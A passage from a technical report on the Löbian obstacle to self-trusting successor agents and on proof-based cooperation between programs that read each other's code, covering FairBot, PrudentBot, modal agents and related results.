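The loss is less serious if the base theory T already settles every question the agent cares about, apart from questions about other reasoners. Every agent in the line keeps all of T, so it loses only some of its ability to vouch for others. Moving from T+1,000,000 to T+999,999 would matter little to such an agent.

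This reply seems right for an agent whose mathematical needs are known in advance, but weaker for an agent that is supposed to improve itself. That agent can give its successors faster hardware and better search methods, but it cannot give them an axiom whose soundness its own system doesn't already establish. Even if human mathematicians persuaded it that some new principle was obviously true, it couldn't build a successor that used it.

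The designers also have to vouch for the starting point. Alan Turing studied towers of this kind in 1939, long before the work on tiling agents, and Solomon Feferman developed the theory in *Transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories* (1962). A computer can handle an infinite ordinal only through a notation, which is a program that describes it. Turing showed that if every number passes some mechanical test, then some notation for ω+1 gives a system that proves this. Feferman showed that with the general soundness schema, suitable notations reach every truth of arithmetic. These results are hard to use because nobody can recognise the right notation without knowing what the tower was supposed to prove. A notation that doesn't describe a genuine ordinal can also make the whole system unsound. The ordinals of the hydra game are a comparatively safe place to start because they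 have simple notations that mathematicians understand well.

### Notes to later selves

An agent that has proved a theorem φ will want to store it in a note so that its successors don't have to prove it again. A successor who finds the note knows that an earlier agent proved φ in a stronger system, but it cannot prove that system sound. The earlier agent can solve this by using a weaker system for the note alone. At step n it checks φ using only T+β, for some β no greater than α_n, and tags the note with β. The agent at step m can rely on the note if β is smaller than α_m, because the soundness of T+β is then one of its axioms. It also has to know that its predecessors tagged notes honestly and that nobody has altered the memory since.

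In the descent from ω·2, a note tagged ω remains usable through step 1,000, when the agent's ordinal is ω+1. It fails one step later, when the ordinal is ω. A note tagged 0 lasts until step 1,001,001. The final agent has no soundness axioms, so it has to prove for itself everything it uses.

Agents should therefore use the lowest tag they can. Theorems that T can prove get the tag 0. If T is PA, the theorem that Hercules beats every hydra needs the tag 1.

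Notes can also cite earlier notes. In a parable from *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a mathematician accepts a theorem because her advisor proved it, but the advisor relied on her own advisor, and so on without end, so nobody ever proved the theorem directly. Tags prevent this because a proof in T+β can rely only on notes with tags smaller than β. A decreasing sequence of ordinals must be finite, so every chain of citations ends at an actual proof.

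No note from an early agent can convince the agent at step m that T+α_m, the system the later agent will be using, is sound. Only a system higher up the tower can prove this, so the note's tag must be larger than α_m, but the agent at step m can accept only tags smaller than α_m. No better tagging scheme would help, because an agent that could accept the note would have proved its own system sound.

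An early agent can leave notes about agents further in the future that agents in between can use. To reason about the agent at step k, the early agent needs to treat T+α_k as sound, which it can do in T+(α_k+1). An agent at an intermediate step m can use the result if α_k+1 is smaller than α_m. Since the ordinal falls at every step, this holds whenever k is at least two steps after m. In the example, the agent at step 1,000,002 has the ordinal 1000, so a note about it carries the tag 1001. The agent at step 1,000,000, whose ordinal is 1002, can use the note. The agent at step 1,000,001 cannot, although it can prove directly that its immediate successor's system is sound. To write such a note, the early agent must already know the later agent's ordinal or an upper bound on it.

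### Why no sound descent goes on forever

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an endless sequence of systems U₀, U₁, U₂, ..., each of which proves the next one sound. The obvious construction, which gives each system the next one's soundness as an axiom, is inconsistent. U₀ can prove that any of its own proofs also works in U₁. Since U₀ has U₁'s soundness as an axiom, it can then prove its own soundness, which by Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent.

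They blocked this argument with a condition. U_n trusts U_{n+1} only if the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a slightly weaker version of the set theory ZFC. Each system can check the condition for any particular n, so it trusts the next one. But U₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, so it can no longer move all its proofs up a level. The resulting systems are consistent, and each trusts another of the same kind. They also prove that ZF is inconsistent, because U₀ can prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition always held. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, observes that the systems are therefore unsound.

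No program can list such an endless sequence of systems without making them unsound, as an example with a button shows. Each agent in an infinite line can press the button or leave it to its successors, and the goal is for someone to press it at least once. Agent n leaves the button alone if U_n proves that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. (The example ignores the time needed to search for the proof.) U_n can prove that some agent after n presses the button, because either agent n+1 presses it, or U_{n+1} proves that a later agent will and, since U_{n+1} is sound, a later agent does. Every system in the sequence proves this about later agents, so every agent leaves the button alone and nobody ever presses it, which makes what the systems proved false.

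A line of agents that counts down through the ordinals avoids this trap. It eventually reaches an agent that cannot prove its successor's system sound, and that agent can no longer use this argument to put off pressing the button. The earlier agents' expectations come true because the descent is finite, which had looked like a defect.

Logic limits what each theory in an endless sequence can prove about the next. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, begin from the result that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories, each proving the 2-consistency of the next. (A 2-consistent theory proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, some checkable relation holds".) Weaker assurances can continue indefinitely. Fallenstein describes an endless sequence of sound theories in which each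 proves that the next is consistent. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) includes a computable sequence in which each theory proves that the next proves no false claim that a program halts. So the limit would not apply to an agent that needed its successors to be right only about whether programs halt, or about whether some checkable condition holds at every future time. It would apply if they also had to be right that a machine will eventually reach a safe state and stay in it for ever, because that claim has the form that 2-consistency covers.

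Ordinals return when the assurances are stronger, even if nobody builds them in. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) study soundness for a class of statements that begin "for every set of numbers". They prove that there is no infinite sequence of suitable theories, computable or not, in which each theory proves the next sound in this sense. This lets them assign every such theory an ordinal rank, which for most of these theories equals the ordinal that logicians already used to measure the theory's strength. The countdown in T+α therefore reflects how proof-based trust works in general, and a cleverer tower is unlikely to remove it.

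### Keeping the same system

Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* is an attempt to let an agent build successors without making them weaker. Every generation uses the same formal system, which has an extra symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified natural number. An axiom says that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves φ, then φ holds with κ−1 in place of κ. So if a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent has grounds to believe that the action is safe for κ−1 steps.

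The proof that the system is consistent starts from κ = 0, where the special axiom requires nothing. If all the axioms are true when κ is some number n, then everything the system proves is also true when κ is n. That is what the special axiom requires when κ is n+1, so κ can be as large as we like. The generations don't lose strength, but they reason about a goal with a time limit in it, and each act of trust uses up one step of the limit. Soares's walkthrough calls this a technical victory, because it is unclear what κ would mean to a real agent or what believing such a theory would involve.

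An agent can also give up the demand for proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. There, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self. The agents use updateless decision theory, so they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations.

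If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, it is easy to show that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, but then it has no separate later decisions to trust. Demski and colleagues also prove a result for an agent that makes each decision as it comes up, but this requires much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one future choice, and the agent must estimate the value of its future best action as accurately as if it already knew what that action was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by allowing an error in the estimate. The conclusion then has an error no larger than the one in the estimate, so the agent fully trusts its later self only if learning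 reduces that error to zero.

These theorems also assume that the agent's payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it reasons. This assumption fails in Agent Simulates Predictor, where the length of an agent's reasoning can affect its payoff. An agent might therefore want to modify itself to become legible to others, and the theorems don't cover that case.

Some proposals change the logic the agent reasons in. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves, and offers two replacements. Weaver's paper adds a predicate for what the agent may assert, in a system that in effect verifies its own soundness. It finds self-modification manageable if the successor may think but not act, a restriction that could mean forbidding a machine to rewrite certain parts of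 its code. The problem becomes much harder once the successor can act.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) is also based on keeping one part of the system fixed. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change to a running system and supplies a proof that the change meets a stated requirement. A small trusted program, the gate, checks the proof and refuses the change if the proof fails. In Amin's demonstration, the requirement is that everything that worked before still gives the same result. The gate accepts a change that makes the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) multiply its numbers and return 24, but refuses one that would double every numerical result.

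The gate checks every proof in full, so accepting a change doesn't require trusting the proposer's reasoning, and the Löbian obstacle does not arise. But the successor loses the freedom that the Vingean principle was meant to protect, because it cannot make this kind of change based on reasoning that the gate hasn't checked. The question of trust returns if a proposed change would alter the gate's own requirements. In Amin's design, such a change must pass another gate one level up, so the gates form a tower too, and Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

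## How can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

An agent that builds its own successor can choose how the successor will reason, but a program in an open-source game has no such control over a program by a different author. It has to establish from the other program's source code alone that cooperating is safe.

Research on such games grew out of Anatol Rapoport's argument, made in the 1960s, that two fully rational players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma should both cooperate. He reasoned that they will decide alike because they face the same situation and reason equally well, so if one cooperates, the other will too. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided the hard question of whether one player's choice can settle another's in this way by replacing the human players with computer programs. He took up a suggestion from K. G. Binmore, who thought cooperation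 in the dilemma irrational but had imagined players with their Gödel numbers (in effect, their source code) written on their foreheads.

Howard imagined a tournament in which every program reads its opponent's code before they play. Two programs score 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. Howard's MIRROR program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Suppose the tournament has five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, and every program plays each of the others once. A defector scores 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A copy of MIRROR scores 2 against each of the other four copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

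Just before his paper went to press, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula from recursion theory. They call any such program a CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of its exact copies.

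A CliqueBot needs access to its own code to make the comparison. It can't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another, and so on. Howard's program has 18 lines of instructions followed by 18 lines of data that repeat them. It can use the data to reconstruct the whole program, including the data lines. This trick is called quining, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that any program can be given access to its own code.

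### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004) developed the general theory in *Program Equilibrium*. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his model, each player submits a program, and the programs then choose the actions. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player can raise their expected payoff by switching programs while the others keep theirs.

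The table below shows the payoffs when each player chooses CliqueBot, DefectBot (which always defects) or CooperateBot (which always cooperates). It uses this report's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row player's listed first.

| | CliqueBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **CooperateBot** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

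If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, in the table or not, the other player's CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both worse than 2. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, because no program can get more than 0 against DefectBot. Access to source code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

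Howard argued that a program could compare only the subroutine that each side uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so two programs could differ in everything else and still cooperate. This was his reply to the objection that two copies of a program are really a single player and so face no dilemma. He also described a pair of programs that recognise each other but not themselves.

Exact comparison can support many other outcomes. In economics, folk theorems show that a repeated game has many equilibria, because players can punish each other in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for games played once. Each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. A program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, perhaps at random, as long as it gives every player at least their threat point.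 All the players submit the same text, which lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and in punishing anyone who submits something else.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 0. Suppose the common program makes player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate half the time. Player 1 then expects 0.5 and player 2 expects 2.5. This lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium because player 1 would get at most 0 by submitting anything else. A later folk theorem by Adam Kalai and colleagues extends the result to correlated play, in which the players' random choices can depend on each other. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009) extends it to general programs, whereas Tennenholtz had used programs without loops. It also reduces payoffs according to the computing time used.

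These equilibria are fragile. If one designer adds a comment to a CliqueBot, the program runs exactly as before, but the two files no longer match, so both programs defect and each player's payoff falls from 2 to 0. Howard noticed that a few extra spaces would do the same, and would split a population into types that refuse to cooperate over minute differences. A designer could add a list of acceptable variants, and Mikio Nakayama proposed a "kinship-recognizing" program that cooperates with a wider class of similar programs. But someone still has to specify in advance what counts as similar, whereas a more flexible program would predict what its opponent will do.

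### FairBot and the Löbian proof

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Like CliqueBot, it uses quining to refer to its own code. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate. Their version treats the two as separate programs, so it also works when different people wrote them in different languages.

Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". The symbol ∧ means "and".

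1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). PA can establish this from the code: FairBot₂ cooperates if A has a proof, and FairBot₁ cooperates if B has one.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Any proof that both cooperate can be turned into a proof that each one does.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, with A ∧ B as φ.

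So PA proves both A and B. FairBot₁ finds a proof of B, FairBot₂ finds a proof of A, and both cooperate.

PA cannot prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every sentence φ, but the proof above needs this principle only for the sentence "both programs cooperate". PA can prove that instance from the programs' code, because a proof of the sentence would cause both programs to cooperate. Each FairBot can therefore predict the other's action even though it cannot prove that the other's proof system is sound.

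The FairBots avoid an infinite regress by searching for proofs instead of running each other's code. Otherwise, predicting FairBot₂'s action would require predicting FairBot₁'s, which would require predicting FairBot₂'s again, and neither program would finish. The five-line proof doesn't trace either program's run. It uses only the fact that each will cooperate if a certain proof exists. Whether that proof exists is an arithmetical fact that doesn't depend on running either program.

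Mutual defection and mutual cooperation may seem equally consistent, but what the programs search for determines which one occurs. Consider TrustBot, a name used here for a program that defects if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects. Let A and B now be the statements that the first and second of two TrustBots defect. The same five lines then prove that both do. The two copies get 0 each, even though TrustBot sounds more generous than FairBot because it cooperates whenever PA has no proof that its opponent defects.

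The proof works despite many other differences between the programs. *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, a draft by Slepnev, describes a program that looks for a proof that it and its opponent will make the same choice, and cooperates if it finds one. The draft then defines a set of programs that never cooperate with a defector and that a formal theory can prove will cooperate in response to such a proof. With suitable limits on proof length, any two programs in the set cooperate, even if their coding style and comments differ. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* explains another approach, suggested by Andrew Critch, that replaces Löb's theorem with a result called Payor's lemma. This approach uses a program that cooperates if its opponent would respond to its hypothetical cooperation by cooperating.

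### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. PA is sound, so whenever FairBot cooperates, the opponent does too. FairBot is therefore unexploitable, meaning it may get 0 but never −1.

An unsound proof system would remove this protection. Suppose FairBot searched for proofs in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and faced an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. The enlarged system proves that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate, but the opponent would defect and collect 3.

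Unexploitability also explains why two FairBots are in equilibrium. A player facing FairBot can get more than 2 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens. The same reasoning applies to any two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other, so the players don't have to agree on one program in advance.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have defected, as CliqueBot does, and gotten 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect and designed another program, PrudentBot, to correct it.

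The definition of FairBot is also idealised. A program that searches through all possible proofs never finishes, so it can never conclude that no proof exists and defect. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore let their agents consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence has a proof. Real programs have to limit the length of the proofs they search.

### Modal agents

FairBot belongs to a larger family whose contests are easy to compute. A *modal agent* decides what to do using only facts about what is provable about its opponent's actions. These may be the opponent's actions towards the agent itself or towards other, simpler modal agents. Each modal agent corresponds to a formula that is true when it cooperates. Against an opponent Z, the formulas for three of the agents above are:

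| Agent | Cooperates with Z if and only if |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ (always true) |
| DefectBot | ⊥ (always false) |
| FairBot | □(Z cooperates with FairBot) |

An agent that considers only how its opponent treats it has rank 0. An agent that also considers how the opponent treats rank-0 agents has rank 1, and so on. This ordering prevents circular definitions.

Every mention of the opponent's action has to come inside a □. Without this rule, one agent could copy its opponent while the opponent does the reverse of what the first agent does, and no pair of actions would satisfy both definitions. Under this rule, a theorem of provability logic guarantees that the two formulas have a solution and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. As Arbital's *Modal combat* explains, one plays a match by substituting the agents' formulas into each other and checking whether the solution is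 true.

### Computing a contest level by level

The solution can be found with a chain of possible worlds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. They will be called levels here. Each level assigns an action to both agents, according to two rules:

- At level 0, every statement that begins with □ counts as true.
- At any higher level, □φ is true if and only if φ is true at every lower level.

Level 0 represents the false supposition that PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. PA cannot rule this out, but PA+1 can, and each further axiom in the PA+n tower rules out one more level. PA proves a sentence about a contest between modal agents if and only if the sentence is true at every level, and PA+n proves it if and only if it is true at level n and every level above.

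When FairBot plays against FairBot, each treats the other's cooperation as provable at level 0, so both cooperate. At level 1 they cooperate again, because both cooperated at level 0. The same happens at every later level, so PA proves that they cooperate, which agrees with the five-line proof.

Against DefectBot, FairBot again cooperates at level 0, where even "DefectBot cooperates" counts as provable. From level 1 on, FairBot defects, because DefectBot defected at a lower level. The table gives FairBot's action first (C for cooperation, D for defection) and also includes its contest with TrustBot.

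| Level | Against FairBot | Against DefectBot | Against TrustBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | C, D |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | D, C |
| 2 | C, C | D, D | D, C |
| 3 and above | C, C | D, D | D, C |

FairBot defects against DefectBot, but the answer settles only at level 1, the second level. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects, but PA does not, because the sentence "FairBot defects" is false at level 0. FairBot playing against DefectBot is the example from the start of this report of a simple program whose behaviour an agent reasoning in PA could not predict.

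The last column shows how a program can lose points because of this gap. TrustBot defects only if PA proves that FairBot defects. FairBot does defect, but proving this requires PA+1, so TrustBot cooperates and gets −1 while FairBot gets 3. A program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect has no protection against defections that its own proof system is too weak to prove.

In every contest between modal agents, the agents' actions eventually stop changing as the levels rise. A statement □φ can change truth value only once, from true to false, because a level where φ fails stays below all later levels. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this to show that an agent's action can change only a limited number of times, since its formula contains finitely many such statements. The action an agent settles on is the one it actually takes. Two of the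 researchers behind the FairBot paper wrote a program that does these calculations, and the team used it to check their results.

### Agents that respond only to behaviour

Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they act alike against everyone. The agent's formula refers only to its opponents' actions, so a comment in their code or a change of programming language doesn't affect its choice. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its exact copy but defects against a copy with different spacing.

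This indifference to code avoids CliqueBot's fragility, but it also limits what simple agents can do. No rank-0 agent can provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. If a rank-0 agent provably cooperates with FairBot, it does so at every level, so FairBot cooperates with it at every level. The agent therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. To tell them apart, an agent has to consider how they treat another agent. For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot, while CooperateBot cooperates with it.

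### Why no modal agent is best

Among programs in general, no agent does at least as well as every other against all opponents. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against that program alone and cooperates with the rest. Howard had already remarked that the best program might depend on the population of opponents.

Considering only modal agents excludes opponents that punish a particular piece of code, but there is still no best agent. Whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, and FairBot gets 0. Against DefectBot, CooperateBot gets −1 and FairBot gets 0. No agent can get the best result against both opponents, because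 TrollBot cooperates only with agents that let DefectBot exploit them.

Other opponents are hard to cooperate with because they settle on a response late. For each number K, Barasz and colleagues define an agent called WaitFairBot, which defects at levels 0 to K. From level K+1 on, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every lower level from K upwards, and otherwise defects. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection at some level. If K is at least that high, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot at level K, because WaitFairBot has acted exactly like DefectBot up to that point. WaitFairBot then defects at every later level. Both get 0, while CooperateBot would have got 2 against the same opponent. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot will therefore miss some chances to cooperate.

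A third difficulty comes from judging agents only by how they do against other modal agents. JustBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. Against modal agents, it acts exactly as FairBot does, so none of them can exploit it. But a program that recognised FairBot's code, cooperated with it and defected against everything else would exploit JustBot every time. A ranking based on modal opponents would rate FairBot and JustBot equally, although of the two only FairBot is safe against all programs.

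Barasz and colleagues didn't expect agents like TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, and left open whether some weaker standard could identify a best agent. Their expectation seems a reasonable basis for dismissing TrollBot, which rewards a pointless sacrifice. WaitFairBot is harder to dismiss, because an opponent might have good reasons for behaviour that only a stronger system can predict.

### Games with several good outcomes

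The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but many games have several, and the players may disagree about which is best. Suppose two people want to eat together, but one prefers Italian food and the other Thai. One writes a program that goes to the Italian restaurant if PA proves that the other program will go there, and otherwise stays at home. The other writes the same program for the Thai restaurant. At level 0 the programs go to different restaurants, and at every later level both stay at home. Löb's theorem can bring about an outcome that both programs are searching for, but it gives them no way to choose which outcome to search for. Barasz and colleagues note that agents modelled on FairBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem of this kind.

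*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* also studies games in which players benefit from being unpredictable. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A modal agent always settles on one side. For any finite list of modal agents, some opposing agent beats them all by responding to the side each one settles on. Choosing an agent at random barely helps, because some finite list of agents will contain nearly all the probability, so the game has no equilibrium in modal agents. This problem disappears if the agents themselves can randomise.

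The post then changes the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, but if only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. The players now do best on average if a fair coin decides which one of them defects, giving each an expected payoff of 5. If they instead choose at random independently of each other, they can average at most about 3.29.

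Even without a shared coin, modal agents can do better than ordinary cooperation, which gives each player 2. The post constructs two agents for each player so that, whichever pair meets, exactly one agent exploits the other. Each player picks one of their two agents at random and has an expected payoff of 5. This is not an equilibrium, because the second player could switch to DefectBot and exploit both of the first player's agents. A more elaborate version is an equilibrium, but the players must choose from an infinite list of agents with no upper limit on rank. If rank is limited, no equilibrium of these agents gives either player more than 2.

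## When do agents with different proof systems fail to cooperate?

The FairBots in the previous contests all searched for proofs in PA. A FairBot that searches for proofs in ZFC, a much stronger system, still cooperates with one that uses PA. It does not need to switch to a weaker system, even though the FairBot with PA cannot prove that ZFC is sound, or even consistent.

### A common core is enough

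Suppose FairBot₁ searches for proofs in T₁ and FairBot₂ searches in T₂. Barasz and colleagues state that the two cooperate if T₁ and T₂ share a core system T₀ that supports Löb's theorem and can prove that T₁ and T₂ each contain T₀. Let □₀, □₁ and □₂ denote provability in T₀, T₁ and T₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

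1. T₀ ⊢ □₁B → A, and T₀ ⊢ □₂A → B. Both follow from the programs' code.
2. T₀ ⊢ □₀B → □₁B, and T₀ ⊢ □₀A → □₂A. T₀ can prove that each of the other systems contains it.
3. T₀ ⊢ □₀(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). A core proof that both cooperate would give each FairBot the proof it is looking for.
4. T₀ ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

T₁ and T₂ contain T₀, so T₁ proves B and T₂ proves A. Each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates. Neither has to trust the other's system, because the proof uses only axioms they share. When one uses PA and the other uses ZFC, PA is the shared core, and the proof doesn't need ZFC's extra axioms.

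FairBots can cooperate even when their proof systems contradict each other. In Barasz and colleagues' example, one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Each system refutes an axiom of the other, so neither FairBot could accept the other's theorems in general. But both systems contain PA, and PA can prove that they do, so the FairBots cooperate and get 2 each.

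The FairBot with the false axiom does well here only because its opponent's cooperation follows from PA. Other opponents can exploit it, as they can any unsound FairBot. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with agents that PA proves will cooperate with DefectBot. The false axiom implies that PA proves everything, including that the FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the FairBot wrongly concludes that TrollBot will cooperate, cooperates in return, and gets −1.

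The common-core result limits the need for Alex Mennen's proposal in *Being legible to other agents by committing to using weaker reasoning systems*. A FairBot only needs to predict one action, which it can do if that action follows from axioms both agents share. An agent that leaves its successors theorems without the proofs still needs to commit to a weaker reasoning system.

### Searches that succeed and searches that fail

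FairBot's cooperation is easy for other agents to verify because it depends on a proof search succeeding. If PA proves φ, some number codes the proof. Both PA and much weaker systems can check that number, so they also prove □φ, the statement that PA proves φ.

Unlike a successful search, a failed search leaves no proof to check. If a search of all PA proofs fails to find one of φ, then φ has no PA proof, which is written ¬□φ. PA cannot prove ¬□φ for any φ. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that PA leaves even one sentence unproved would prove that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

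PA+1 can prove that some of PA's searches fail, such as the search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, but it cannot prove that any of its own searches fail. An agent that needs to know that another agent's unbounded search fails must therefore use a system that proves the other agent's system consistent. It doesn't have to prove that system sound, but it must still be the stronger of the two.

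*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* gives an example where this difference can matter a lot. In its first construction, agent A cooperates if and only if PA proves "if A cooperates, B cooperates", and B cooperates if PA proves that A does. This works because A cooperates only after a successful proof search, so whenever A cooperates, PA can prove it. If A might also cooperate for some other reason, such as the failure of a different search, PA could no longer prove that B always cooperates when A does, and A's original search might fail.

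The post's remedy is for A to look for a proof of a weaker claim, "if PA proves that A cooperates, B cooperates", which follows directly from B's code. A finds the proof and cooperates. This is provable in PA, so B cooperates too. A may also have reasons to cooperate that B can't verify, but they don't matter as long as B can verify one.

Agents that run several proof searches in order encounter failed searches even when they reason about themselves. The agent in orthonormal's version of Newcomb's problem first looked for a proof of the best payoff and moved on to the next only if it found none. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* discusses similar agents built on updateless decision theory. In a later search, such an agent may need to assume that the systems used in earlier searches are consistent, and it cannot do so in PA. The remedy is to use a stronger system each time, with PA+n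 for the nth search.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues defend defecting to gain that point, using the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it won't, whatever the person does. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would repay the virus by going out and infecting their friends. If the virus could predict the person's behaviour and mutate accordingly, one might well negotiate with it.

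PrudentBot is their attempt to make that distinction. It cooperates with an opponent X if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The condition PrudentBot checks in PA makes it unexploitable, since PA is sound. PrudentBot also checks a condition in PA+1 to test whether X's cooperation depends on its opponent's behavior.

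PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot. But CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1, which is sound, does not prove that CooperateBot defects against it. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3.

PrudentBot's check in PA+1 succeeds against FairBot. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 can prove that PA does not prove this. PrudentBot then cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. This is the same circular dependence as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation.

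When PrudentBot plays another PrudentBot, the check in PA+1 succeeds because PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that PA proves will cooperate. The Löbian circle then makes both cooperate.

The level-by-level method gives the same answers. A search in PA+1 counts as successful at a given level if the sentence is true at every lower level except level 0. PrudentBot's action comes first.

| Level | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
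|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| 2 and above | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system to check whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. A version that used PA for both of its checks would find no proof that FairBot or its own copy defects against DefectBot. It would then defect against both opponents and get 0 where PrudentBot gets 2.

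PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent acts against a third agent, DefectBot, because no rank-0 agent can provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. This check gives PrudentBot rank 1.

### Strengthening one check or the other

PrudentBot defects against some opponents that would have been safe partners. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes one such agent, here called DoubleBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. DoubleBot cooperates with its own copy by Löb's theorem, and it is unexploitable because PA is sound, so such a proof means that the opponent does cooperate. But proving that DoubleBot defects against DefectBot requires proving ¬□□⊥, the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore defects, DoubleBot defects too, and each gets 0.

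A version of PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the check against DefectBot would cooperate with DoubleBot, and each would get a payoff of 2. Barasz and colleagues point out that this check can use a much higher PA+n, which lets the agent cooperate with more partners just as safely. Its other check, in PA, still protects it from exploitation. LaVictoire and colleagues add that for any two agents in their paper, some PA+n can prove how they act against each other.

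Strengthening the *other* check has the opposite effect. Each of the three versions of PrudentBot below uses a pair of proof systems, the first to prove that its opponent cooperates with it and the second to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

| | PA, PA+1 | PA, PA+100 | PA+1, PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PA, PA+1** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| **PA, PA+100** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
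| **PA+1, PA+2** | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

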